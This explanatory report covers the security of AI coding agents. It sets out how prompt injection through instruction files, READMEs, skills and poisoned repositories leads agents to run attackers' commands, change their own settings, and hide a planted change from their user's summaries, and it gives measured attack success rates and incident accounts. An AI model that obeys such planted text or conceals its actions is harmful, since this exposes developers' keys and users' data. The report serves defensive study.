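# Developers' reliance on AI coding tools and the security of the platforms that host AI-generated code

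## How is software built with AI, and where can outsiders get in?

AI coding tools use a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to write or change software. Early tools suggested the next line as a programmer typed. Current ones take a task described in plain English, work on it for minutes or hours, and return a finished change. Some also publish the result on the web. Professional programmers use these tools daily, as do many people who have never written code.

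Developers have long built software using material from strangers. Security researchers worry about AI coding tools because the tools bring in more of this material, act on it faster, and sometimes follow instructions that somebody has hidden inside it.

### Autocomplete, coding agents and app builders

AI coding tools differ most in what they do without the programmer's approval. An autocomplete tool, such as the first version of GitHub Copilot, only suggests a few lines inside the programmer's editor. The programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion, and runs the code separately. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates this generation to 2020–2022. Chat assistants, which produce code in a conversation, came next, and agents have been the current generation since 2024.

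*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the task. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to read or edit a file, run a command or fetch a web page. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the accumulated text and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

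During that loop, the harness may ask the user for permission, typically before it runs a command, but the user can set it to accept everything. *Survey Questions*, from DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations deliver software, describes agent mode as AI working in the background, "possibly making changes without direct oversight".

An app builder, such as Lovable, Replit or Base44, also takes over the hosting. The user describes an app in a chat window, and the service generates the code, picks the components, sets up a database and runs the result on its own machines. Many users accept the code largely unread, a habit called vibe coding. The companies market these services to people outside engineering. In *"We're way past vibes," says Lovable's Anton Osika*, Constantin (2026) reports the chief executive's argument that the people closest to a problem should build the software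 for it, "not people with certain types of certifications". Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable* that, by the company's own account, 80% of its builders are non-technical.

### How many people work this way

From May to July 2026, 90% of professional developers used a coding agent at work at least weekly and 68% used one daily, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 15,000 people. The report defines professional developers as people who write code in one of six job roles, though about nine in ten respondents were programmers or software engineers. JetBrains sells programming tools, including agents. It reweighted the answers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its own products, which helps, but people who answer long surveys about developer tools may still be unusually keen on them.

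Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives a lower figure for a different measure, reporting that 66% of AI users use coding agents. Its respondents are not a random sample either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that they choose to take part, and that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, recruits them mainly through its own channels. The two surveys differ on the exact level of agent use, but both strongly suggest that it is a majority practice.

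Public code provides similar evidence that doesn't rely on surveys. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched 12,794 projects started after late August 2025. They found traces of coding agents in 72%, with a high estimate of 76%. For older projects, the range was 26% to 33%. A trace might be a settings file for an agent or a saved change that credits one as co-author. A project counts if it has a single trace, so these percentages don't measure how much of the code agents wrote.

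The sample covers only projects with at least 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 100 saved changes and 5,000 lines of code. Many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, which probably raises the figure. However, users can switch the traces off, which lowers it.

The best numbers on app builders come from the companies themselves. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports more than 60 million projects since the service launched in November 2024, and over 900 million visits a month to apps built with it. The project total includes those that people soon abandoned, and the traffic figure counts visits rather than people. Even so, the apps get a lot of traffic, and most of their makers could not check the software.

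### Where the pieces live

Building software with AI involves four kinds of platform. A code host, such as GitHub, stores repositories, which contain a project's files and the history of every change. It also stores the conversation around them, including bug reports ("issues") and proposed changes ("pull requests"). On a public project, almost anyone with an account can usually add to that conversation. Code hosts also run CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), which automatically tests, builds and releases code whenever a repository changes.

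A package registry is a public store of software components that programmers install by name. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm, and Python programmers use PyPI. A program's dependencies are the components written by other people that it needs to run.

Add-on marketplaces, which are newer, distribute extensions for the agents themselves. These include skills (bundles of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task) and connectors that link an agent to outside services, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The marketplace stores the add-on, which then runs wherever the agent runs.

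An app host runs the finished program at a public address and often stores its users' data. App builders are app hosts that also include an agent.

### A booking site, from request to web address

Suppose a freelance developer, Mara, is making a website for a physiotherapy clinic. She opens a coding agent on her laptop and types "build me a booking site". Nothing she does below is unusual.

Before the model produces anything, the harness gathers context. Mara started from a free template she copied from GitHub, which includes an instruction file, AGENTS.md, that many agents load automatically and treat as guidance. So the agent reads Mara's five-word request and then a page by the template's author, whom she has never met. The agent runs under Mara's account on the laptop, so it can open whatever she can, including the saved keys that log her in to other services. The exception is if she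 has confined it to a sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and credentials a program can reach.

Next the agent looks up how other people handle calendars and time zones. It fetches documentation, a blog post and a GitHub discussion of a similar bug. Anyone with a website could have written the blog post, and anyone with a free account could have joined the discussion. The agent uses Mara's internet connection. If she has linked the agent to her GitHub account, it also uses her access to private repositories.

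The clinic wants reminders by text message, so Mara adds a skill, written by another stranger, that is supposed to set them up. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that publishing a skill can take no more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no security review. The skill's instructions are added to everything else the agent has read, and its scripts run with the agent's permissions, which are the same as Mara's.

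Then the site needs a calendar that visitors can click on. The agent runs a command to install a calendar package from npm instead of writing one. The registry delivers that package along with its dependencies and their dependencies, which can easily number in the hundreds for a modern website. Anyone who controls one of these packages can change the code that gets installed. On many registries, a package can also include a script that runs during installation, and here it would run with Mara's permissions. Mara did not choose the package. The model generated its name from patterns in its training data or from something it had just read, so the name might not belong to a real package.

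The agent now starts the half-built site, reads the error messages, edits the code and tries again. A package's author can make it print any text, including text that looks like an ordinary error message. By this stage, the agent can probably also read a database password stored in a settings file.

When the tests pass, the agent uploads the code to GitHub and the CI/CD automation starts. The automation runs on GitHub's machines with credentials that the project keeps there, such as the key for releasing a new version. It reads the repository and, depending on how Mara configured it, may also read changes that outsiders have proposed. Some projects add a second agent to this automation to sort bug reports or review changes. If the repository is public, anyone could have written those bug reports.

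Last, the app host starts the program, connects it to its database and gives it a web address. Mara may well do this part by hand, since Stack Overflow found that only 20% of those who develop with AI use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Once the site is up, the coding agent is no longer involved. The site reads whatever anyone on the internet sends it, and it uses its own access to the clinic's database. If the database has no rules about who may see which rows, or the rules are too loose, a visitor could read every patient's appointments without deceiving an AI.

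If the clinic's receptionist had typed the same request into an app builder, the steps would have been much the same, but they would have happened inside one company's service and mostly out of her sight. Her laptop would have been safer because the agent would have worked on the company's machines. But nobody with Mara's training would have looked at the packages or the database rules before the site went live.

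### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Mara did not write most of what her agent read. The danger in that may not be obvious, because a dishonest web page does not normally make a computer do anything.

Conventional programs can keep commands and data apart. When the booking site looks up a patient called Smith, a well-written program sends the database the command and the name separately. If a visitor types something that looks like a command into the name box, the database still treats it as a name.

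Language models have no equivalent of that separation. The harness joins the agent maker's standing instructions, Mara's request, the template's guidance and the blog post into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model computes a likely continuation of the whole. Special markers can show where the user's message and a fetched page start, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. But because the model learns to respond to those markers through training, it does so with some probability, and no mechanism enforces it. Liu and colleagues write that there is "no structural boundary" between trusted instructions and untrusted content. Maloyan and Namiot judge that training a model to rank its sources reduces attacks but doesn't eliminate them.

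Prompt injection exploits this gap. An attacker plants instructions in material that an AI will read, and the AI follows them as if its user had written them. Liu and colleagues observe that against a simple chatbot, the damage is bad text, which a person can read and reject. A coding agent, however, can run the attacker's command before anyone has a chance to reject it.

### Trusting strangers was normal before AI

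Not all of Mara's exposure comes from AI. A program's supply chain is everything and everyone that contributes to it before it reaches its users. Software supply chains have depended on trust in strangers for decades. Programmers seldom read the packages they install, let alone the packages those depend on. Registries let nearly anyone publish, which is a large part of why they are useful.

Trust in contributors sometimes fails badly, even when no coding agent is deceived. In March 2024 an engineer noticed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing helpful work on the project, gained permission to release new versions, and then secretly added the backdoor.

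AI changes this arrangement in two ways. First, a model now makes many of the choices that a programmer used to make, and whether people still check those choices is a separate question. Second, plain prose is now part of the supply chain. A project's README file used to be harmless to a computer because only humans acted on it, but a coding agent takes it as input just as it takes code.

### The attack surface and its three victims

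A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can put something in or get something out. Mara's includes the template, the blog post, the GitHub discussion, the skill, several hundred packages, the automation and the live site. Very little of it takes skill to reach. Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by what they can do. The lowest rank covers people who can only post content, such as an issue, a code comment or a web page, and the next covers people who can publish an add-on. The top rank covers people who can intercept network traffic, which nothing in the booking story requires. The ranking leaves out people who publish ordinary packages and people who visit the finished site, but Mara is exposed to both.

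An attack can harm Mara, who may lose her files, her keys and control of her laptop. It can also harm the platforms, if the attacker turns their automation against them or uses their name to distribute malware to other customers. The clinic's patients can be hurt too, although they chose none of these tools and have no way to inspect them.

Harm can spread from one of these groups to another. A thief who steals Mara's npm key can publish a malicious package under her name, which then harms every developer who installs it. But the harms can also be separate and need different remedies. A good sandbox on Mara's laptop would protect her keys, but not the patients whose records the live site gives to anyone who requests them.

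## Does relying on AI remove checks that used to stop attacks?

By the end of the booking project, Mara's agent had installed a package she didn't choose and run commands she may not have read. Relying on AI makes developers like her easier to attack only if they check less, or check worse, than they otherwise would, and if the checks they skip would have stopped an attacker. Researchers have measured how checking weakens reasonably well, but apart from a few laboratory tests, the claim that attacks succeed because of it is mostly inference.

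### Three meanings of dependence

A developer can depend on AI by using it often, by handing decisions over to it, or by losing the ability to work or judge without it. These don't always occur together. If Mara uses her agent every day but reads each command before it runs, she has given up no check. The clinic's receptionist might use an app builder only once and give up nearly every check.

Using an AI agent more often mostly means that it installs more packages and reads more web pages. Handing a decision over to the agent removes a check entirely. A developer's loss of skill is harder to notice, because the developer still looks at the code or command but can't tell whether anything is wrong with it.

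Two early experiments, both from before today's AI agents, counted security flaws that developers let in by accident and did not include an attacker. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a much-cited Stanford study, found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, whose participants wrote C code with only 10% more security bugs when they had AI suggestions.

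### Choosing a package

A programmer who needs a calendar component can compare a few, see which ones other people use, and pick one. This was never a strong check, but it meant that a person chose the package before it was downloaded from the registry and installed on a laptop.

*How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports measurements by the company Bloom Security across dozens of organisations. AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting their dependencies. Bloom sells security products, and its figures don't show how many of these packages a person looked at first, or how many the same developers used to install by hand. The claim that fewer bad packages get turned away is therefore inferred from the number of installs rather than measured.

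### Approving a command

The evidence on commands is much better. Users can refuse when an agent asks permission to run one, but they rarely do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. Carelessness shows in how people treat the dangerous requests, which Anthropic also tested. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

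The usual explanation is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The experiment gives this some support, since testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

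The 13.6% figure may be too low, because the testers were working in a test environment where a bad command could not harm them, and because Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Developers probably do somewhat better on their own machines, but they are unlikely to do well.

Approval prompts can fail as a check partly because they show users too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, finds that most approval prompts in real products display a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. That paper examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and counted the user's review as a contributing factor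 in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

Many people have turned off prompts that ask them to approve a coding agent's actions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

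People's own accounts of how they handle permission requests are only slightly better. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

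The same problem affects people who aren't programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied people without professional software backgrounds, who are more like the customers of app builders. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, participants explicitly approved most of the overreach.

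These results show that people approve things they shouldn't, but don't yet connect that to dependence on AI. The closest evidence is *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of those surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review.

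Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval of the seven types of action without close review, and found significant correlations in 48 of the 77 pairs, ranging from 0.16 to 0.43. They found no sign that developers who delegated more made up for it with other safeguards. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were no more careful, and 70% of them often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that heavy use doesn't fully explain it.

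The survey's sample was not designed to be representative, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions as incomplete, rushed or otherwise unreliable. The answers also describe what people think they do, which may differ from what they actually do. A correlation can't show that delegating makes people careless, since careless people may delegate more.

### Reading a change

Reviewing code carefully may not make up for approving an agent's actions carelessly. A command that copies Mara's keys to a stranger's server may leave no trace in the finished code, so she could read every line of the booking site and find nothing wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 52% of developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference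 small enough to be due to chance.

Reviewers also struggle to check AI-generated code. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Salerno and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that changes written partly by AI were merged faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than changes written by humans alone. Reviewers may be approving AI code without checking it carefully, or the AI changes may have been simpler.

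A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students one of two AI tools for building a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own code without seeing it in full.

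The students with the agent built better games but understood them less. Their average comprehension score was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower (Cohen's d), a gap researchers conventionally call large. Among students with the agent, those who accepted its edits automatically answered 62% of the questions correctly, while those who accepted changes file by file answered 78%, still below the chatbot group's average. However, these two subgroups had only six and seven members, and the students who reviewed file by file already knew more about web programming.

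The experiment measured whether students could recall and explain their own game programs just after making them. People who can't do this would plausibly also miss a malicious line of code, but that is an inference, because nobody planted malicious code in the games.

### Noticing what is missing

Some of the worst failures are omissions. If nobody writes a rule about who may read the appointments on a clinic's booking site, the site still looks finished. A reviewer has no suspicious line to catch, so the only protection is somebody who knows that such a rule should exist.

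*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) tested something similar. Novices built an application with AI help, and the researchers then removed some of its error handling. The app still seemed to work under ideal conditions. Participants who had used AI without restrictions checked buttons and other visible parts, but the fault was in how the program fetched its data. They had never learned what the code behind the buttons was supposed to do.

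Experienced programmers worry about this too. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 agent users, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Of these, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, and 12 named the erosion of their own understanding of the code. The sample is tiny, and the survey recorded people's concerns, not how often these problems occur. But Wu and colleagues found that 41% of developers often see agents claim to have finished when parts are missing or broken, so people have many chances to overlook something.

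### Losing the ability to judge

The best-known evidence on skill is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The 52 participants had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could ask a chat assistant that was able to write the full solution, and half worked without AI. They all then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

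Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that participants who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The effect size was d = 0.74 (p = 0.010). The gap was widest on debugging questions, which is concerning because people who supervise AI code have to find its faults. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI.

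How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four participants who handed all the coding to the AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as people with no AI. Two participants had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86%. This is weak evidence, because participants chose their own approach and the groups had only two to seven people. Still, the pattern suggests that handing over the thinking does more harm than using the tool.

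Other studies have similar findings. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. Because that study is observational, the association may exist because weaker learners turn to AI more.

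Shen and Tamkin measured what people failed to learn in a single session with a new library. They didn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already had, which is what many people mean by dependence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale on which people use these tools, and that usage data covers that scale but can't measure learning. It explicitly doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale. None of these quizzes and puzzles included an attack, so the claim that weaker skills lead to more successful attacks is entirely an inference.

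### Does it matter how the user asks?

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included an attack and removed the human check completely. They tested whether the way a user delegates a task to the agent changes how often an attack succeeds through a poisoned repository, one where an attacker has planted malicious code.

Researchers took 20 popular open-source projects and planted code in each that would send a file from the computer to an outside server. In half of the runs, the malicious code was in a file that the task would involve. In the other half, that file only called a script hidden deeper in the project. The agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, worked in an isolated container and could run any command without asking. An attack counted as successful if the stolen data reached the researchers' server.

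The researchers varied the task, the wording of the request and the extra instructions included with it. To vary the wording, they collected prompts posted on social media, kept 635 and sorted them by style. They then had a model rewrite each request in three of those styles without changing the task. They ran every combination 40 times, for 1,920 runs.

| What the user varied | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
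|---|---|---|
| **Task** | | |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| **Wording** | | |
| Plain | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 11.9% |
| Very short, with details missing | 20.5% | 10.6% |
| Vague, with typing errors | 26.5% | 11.9% |
| **Extra instructions** | | |
| None | 22.6% | 10.5% |
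| Ordinary skills | 25.5% | 10.1% |
| Skills plus security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% |

The wording of the prompt made little difference. Only very short prompts produced significantly different results from plain ones (p = 0.036), and with three styles to compare, that could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the difference. In one passage they suggest that a short prompt makes the agent explore more thoroughly and come across the poisoned file, but in another they describe a case where the agent ran fewer tests and stopped before it reached the malicious code. The second explanation is more convincing, because the agent gave slightly fewer warnings after short prompts and completed fewer tasks. Either way, the result doesn't justify writing vaguer prompts for safety.

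The task mattered far more. An attack was about five times as likely to succeed when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug, although the malicious code entered through a test file in both cases. Much of the difference arises because running the tests is likely to run the planted code. But the agent also gave fewer warnings when running tests. In the runs without extra instructions, it opened the poisoned file in 72% of the test jobs and warned the user in only 11% of those cases, compared with 36% of the cases where it opened the poisoned file while installing the project. Zhu and colleagues think the agent treats a setup file as something to inspect and a test file as something to run.

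Security rules led to more warnings but no clear drop in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. The choice of agent mattered more. Without extra instructions, attacks succeeded in 7.7% of runs with OpenCode, a different agent running the same GPT-5.4 model, and in 6.6% with Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Both agents also completed fewer tasks, so they may have avoided some attacks by doing less.

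This is the most direct evidence that what a user delegates affects whether an attack works, but it doesn't show that delegating is more dangerous than doing the job by hand. If Mara had copied one of these projects and typed the test command herself, the planted code could still have run. To find out, researchers would have to give developers the same poisoned project with and without an agent and count how many in each group fall for the attack. None of the studies above did that. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who approved a command that would have done damage in real life, but all of them were supervising an agent, so there is no comparison group.

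### The case that little is lost

Some developers do supervise their agents closely. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced developers plan the work with their agents and monitor them to protect quality. They also cite usage records from millions of Claude Code sessions, which show that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, since users who reject only 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People seem to save their attention for decisions they find meaningful.

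That is a sensible way to get good software, but it is less reassuring as a defense against attacks. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An attacker who wants to steal Mara's keys has good reason to let the booking site turn out as she asked, because she would then have less reason to step in.

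Relying on AI can also make people more capable. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a small study of programmers changing unfamiliar code, those with AI succeeded more often than those without. Results were mixed for those who delegated the writing or debugging. One who handed over most of the coding failed, while another who broke the problem into steps did very well.

The strongest argument for relying on AI is that the human check was already poor and an automated one can do better. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the same dangerous commands it had shown the testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of them. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had let through. Its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated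 reviewer contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This second comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own approval mode and a model graded the harm.

The vendor has a stake in the result, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 14% to 89%. The gap means that handing over a decision can make a developer safer if the decision goes to a separate check that works. The danger comes from handing it to an agent that nothing else checks, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment and in the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with permissions bypassed.

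Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Mara could probably do that for the clinic's database, but the receptionist using an app builder could not, because she would not know what to look for.

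## How can text in a repository or document take over a coding agent?

A coding agent's model reads a stranger's text and its user's request as one sequence, which makes prompt injection possible. For an attack to succeed, the model has to read the planted text, the text has to change what the agent does next, and the harness has to carry out the resulting command.

### From a planted sentence to a stolen key

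Suppose a dishonest person wrote Mara's free template. Its AGENTS.md file contains the usual advice on file names and code style, plus a paragraph that presents a harmful command as a routine setup step. Mara copies the template and never opens the file.

When Mara starts her agent in that folder, the harness loads AGENTS.md before the model does any work. She then asks for a booking site. The model's plan depends on everything it has read, so it may now include running the author's command between setting up the project and building the calendar. The rest of the job goes on as normal, and Mara may get exactly the site she wanted.

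The model then produces a tool call containing the command, which the harness treats like any other tool call. Depending on Mara's settings, the harness requests her approval, sends the command to an automated reviewer, or runs it without review. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic has made the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code, so many users no longer see an approval request at this point.

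If the command runs, it runs with Mara's permissions. It might read her saved keys and send them to the attacker's server. Or it might download and start a program, which is usually worse because the attacker's program can run without the model. It can keep running after Mara closes the agent and look for more keys later.

Unlike planted text, the poisoned repositories that Zhu and colleagues tested contained malicious code, so the agent only had to run the project's tests for the attack to work. Planted text works only if the model follows it, but the attacker doesn't need to get any code into the project, and a comment or a web page may be enough.

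*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on agent permissions, lists five places in a project from which untrusted text reaches a coding agent: the README, AGENTS.md, skill files, source code and command output. Unlike AGENTS.md, a README or a code comment reaches the model only if the agent reads it while working on its task.

### Instruction files

An instruction file is useful to an attacker because the agent is supposed to follow it. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how well attacks through these files work on two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They took five instruction files from a popular public collection, paired each with a real project, and inserted 314 different malicious instructions into the files, one at a time. The malicious instructions came from a public library of security tests and covered 70 techniques in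 MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers reworded any that sounded openly criminal.

A script then opened each project, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the instruction file, and recorded the commands the agent ran over the next three minutes. Both editors had automatic approval switched on, so nobody checked the commands before they ran.

In Cursor's automatic mode, which picks the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The rates also varied by type of harm:

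| Purpose of the planted instruction | Success rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Get a first foothold | 93.3% | 15 |
| Explore the computer and its files | 91.1% | 280 |
| Damage or disrupt the system | 83.0% | 100 |
| Contact an attacker's server | 80.0% | 85 |
| Gather data | 77.0% | 100 |
| Run malicious code | 75.3% | 150 |
| Gain higher permissions | 71.5% | 190 |
| Find passwords and keys | 68.2% | 195 |
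| Avoid security tools | 67.6% | 565 |
| Stay on the machine | 62.7% | 185 |
| Send data out | 55.6% | 45 |

The rates near the top are less alarming than they look, because exploring the computer includes tasks, such as listing its settings, that an agent might do in legitimate work. Sending data out, the step that completes a theft, had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only nine instructions across five projects.

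Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a matching command, even if the command didn't do everything the attacker wanted. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had run to completion. They ran each test once.

The editor made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. On one TypeScript project, attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time in Cursor with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41.1% in Copilot with the same model. With Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 69.1% and 52.2%. What each company builds around the model seems to matter at least as much as the choice between these two models.

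The user's request made little difference. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded under each of five requests, including one to rewrite the README. Zhu and colleagues found that the task matters a lot, but their malicious code ran only if the agent reached it, whereas an agent loads an instruction file whatever the task.

The attacker's wording, by contrast, made a large difference. Most attacks worked when the planted text presented the command as required, but all 20 failed when it gave only a technical excuse.

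These success rates are for 2025 editors and models and are probably out of date. Attacks have also become less crude. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) uses instruction files to steer agents towards packages that don't exist, which an attacker could then register. According to the paper, a planted sentence has less effect in a long instruction file, and the attack is designed to overcome this.

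A malicious dependency can also supply the instruction file. In a demonstration by NVIDIA, a dependency checked whether Codex was running and, if so, wrote its own AGENTS.md into the project. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and to leave the change out of its summaries. An attacker who can do this is already running code on the machine, but the file helps them alter the finished program without the developer noticing.

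### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, *Markdown Is the New Executable*, from the security company Forever Security, reported an attempted attack on a real user through a planted instruction file. A customer's agent tried to install an npm package that researchers had already identified as malicious. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, which targeted Codex and looked like ordinary engineering notes. The company says its software blocked the installation before any code ran.

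Nobody knows how the file got there. According to the post's headline, attackers can drop such files "from the web", and the company's argument for this is plausible. A web page can make a browser save a file to Downloads without a click, and whoever controls the page can choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but they don't block text files. The researchers built a page that did this, and it worked, so the file could have arrived this way. The customer might also have received it inside some other download. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, a security engineer's reading of the case, David (2026) also treats the file's origin as undetermined.

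The researchers then opened the customer's file with Codex on an isolated virtual machine. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, and that it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. Given any task in that folder, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, even in an unrelated project.

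According to the original post, as Markovic quotes it, Codex ran the malware "in more than 90% of attempts". Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the team ran the real package only once. The file was 13 kilobytes long, or several pages of text. Although a long file can dilute a planted instruction, the researchers believe that this file's length and dull tone helped disguise the instruction, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

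For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md file, which instructed the agent to change its settings so that its requests would pass through a supposed internal company gateway. The gateway was actually a server controlled by the attacker, who could then steal the user's login token, which is sent with each request. This worked about 50% of the time, and the researchers found Claude much harder to fool. But the two attacks were different, so the percentages aren't a fair comparison of the agents, and they don't show that the customer's file would have worked on Claude Code. Claude Code would at least read that file now. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that since September Claude Code has loaded AGENTS.md wherever it finds no CLAUDE.md.

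Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and KIberblick cautions that the company's post is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The estimate of how many people are at risk looks especially unreliable. The post says in one place that about half of customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder, but in another that half of companies have employees who run these agents at all, which is a much weaker claim.

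The company also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. This conclusion seems hasty, because the agent makers chose that design and could decide not to load instructions from a folder that browsers write to.

### READMEs and other ordinary documents

A README has less authority than an instruction file, and agents sometimes reject a blunt command in ordinary project text. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, planted an instruction for AI agents to delete the tool's tests and code. According to AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

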